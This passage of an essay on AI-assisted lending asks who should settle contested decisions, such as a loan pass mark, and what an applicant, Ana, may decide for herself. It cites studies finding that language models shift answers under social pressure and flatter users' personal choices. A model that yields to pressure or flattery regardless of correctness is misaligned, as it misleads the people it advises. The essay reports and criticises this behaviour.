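A language model shouldn't settle such a question by changing its answer in conversation. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models moral dilemmas in which either choice was defensible. The models generally moved towards views close to their own and resisted distant ones, and a position influenced a model more if the researchers presented it as the model's own earlier answer. Some of the more capable models resisted a majority but yielded to a unanimous group. None of these influences depends on whether the opposing view is right. A caseworker on the phone with a distressed applicant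 isn't well placed to settle the question either.

Whoever makes the choice must have the authority to make it for all applicants, and must answer for it. At a private lender that is probably the board, within limits set by law. For a public benefit it should be a legislature, or officials acting under its instructions. Combining several stakeholders' norms in a program doesn't avoid the choice, since somebody still has to rank them.

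The board has an interest in profit, which is a good reason to involve other people in the decision. The lender could set up a panel of borrowers, refused applicants, staff and a domestic violence charity, and show them who would get a loan at 45 and at 50 points and what each would cost. But a panel doesn't guarantee fairness. Borrowers who would pay slightly more interest could outvote the few applicants who have fled violence, and people who never complain are unlikely to volunteer. A reasonable compromise is to let the panel propose a rule, and require the board to adopt it or publish its reasons for refusing.

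Once the board has decided on a rule, a caseworker should apply it even if Ana disagrees. Her objection still deserves an answer, and the board should consider it when it next reviews the rule.

### What is hers to decide

When a decision is Ana's own, the system should give way if she insists. She can withdraw her application, keep the reason for her move private, or reject the suggestion that she stay at her address. *FIGS* (2026), a set of rules for evaluating chatbots, sensibly allows firm advice but fails any reply that overrides a decision the user has already made.

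An adviser can respect a choice without endorsing it, for example by telling Ana that a loan looks too expensive and still helping her apply for it. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) found that eight models accepted a false claim about a well-established fact in only 1.3% of conversations, but endorsed the user's position on a personal choice in 77.0%.

Autonomy usually gives people more power to refuse than to demand. A competent patient can refuse antibiotics for any reason, but can't make a doctor prescribe them. Similarly, Ana can turn down a loan, but she can't require a lender to risk its money on her.

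Ana's wishes should count for more when the lender refuses her for her own good. The lender described earlier requires 50 points partly because it counts €1,800 of harm to each borrower who defaults. Ana would bear that harm herself, so if she understands the risk and wants to take it, the lender could leave that harm out of the calculation. The pass mark would then fall to 45, and with her file corrected, she would get the loan.

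This argument has limits. Someone desperate for money may agree to a debt that will ruin her, which is partly why responsible lending laws exist. But a lender that refuses Ana a loan in her own interest should at least ask what she thinks her interests are.
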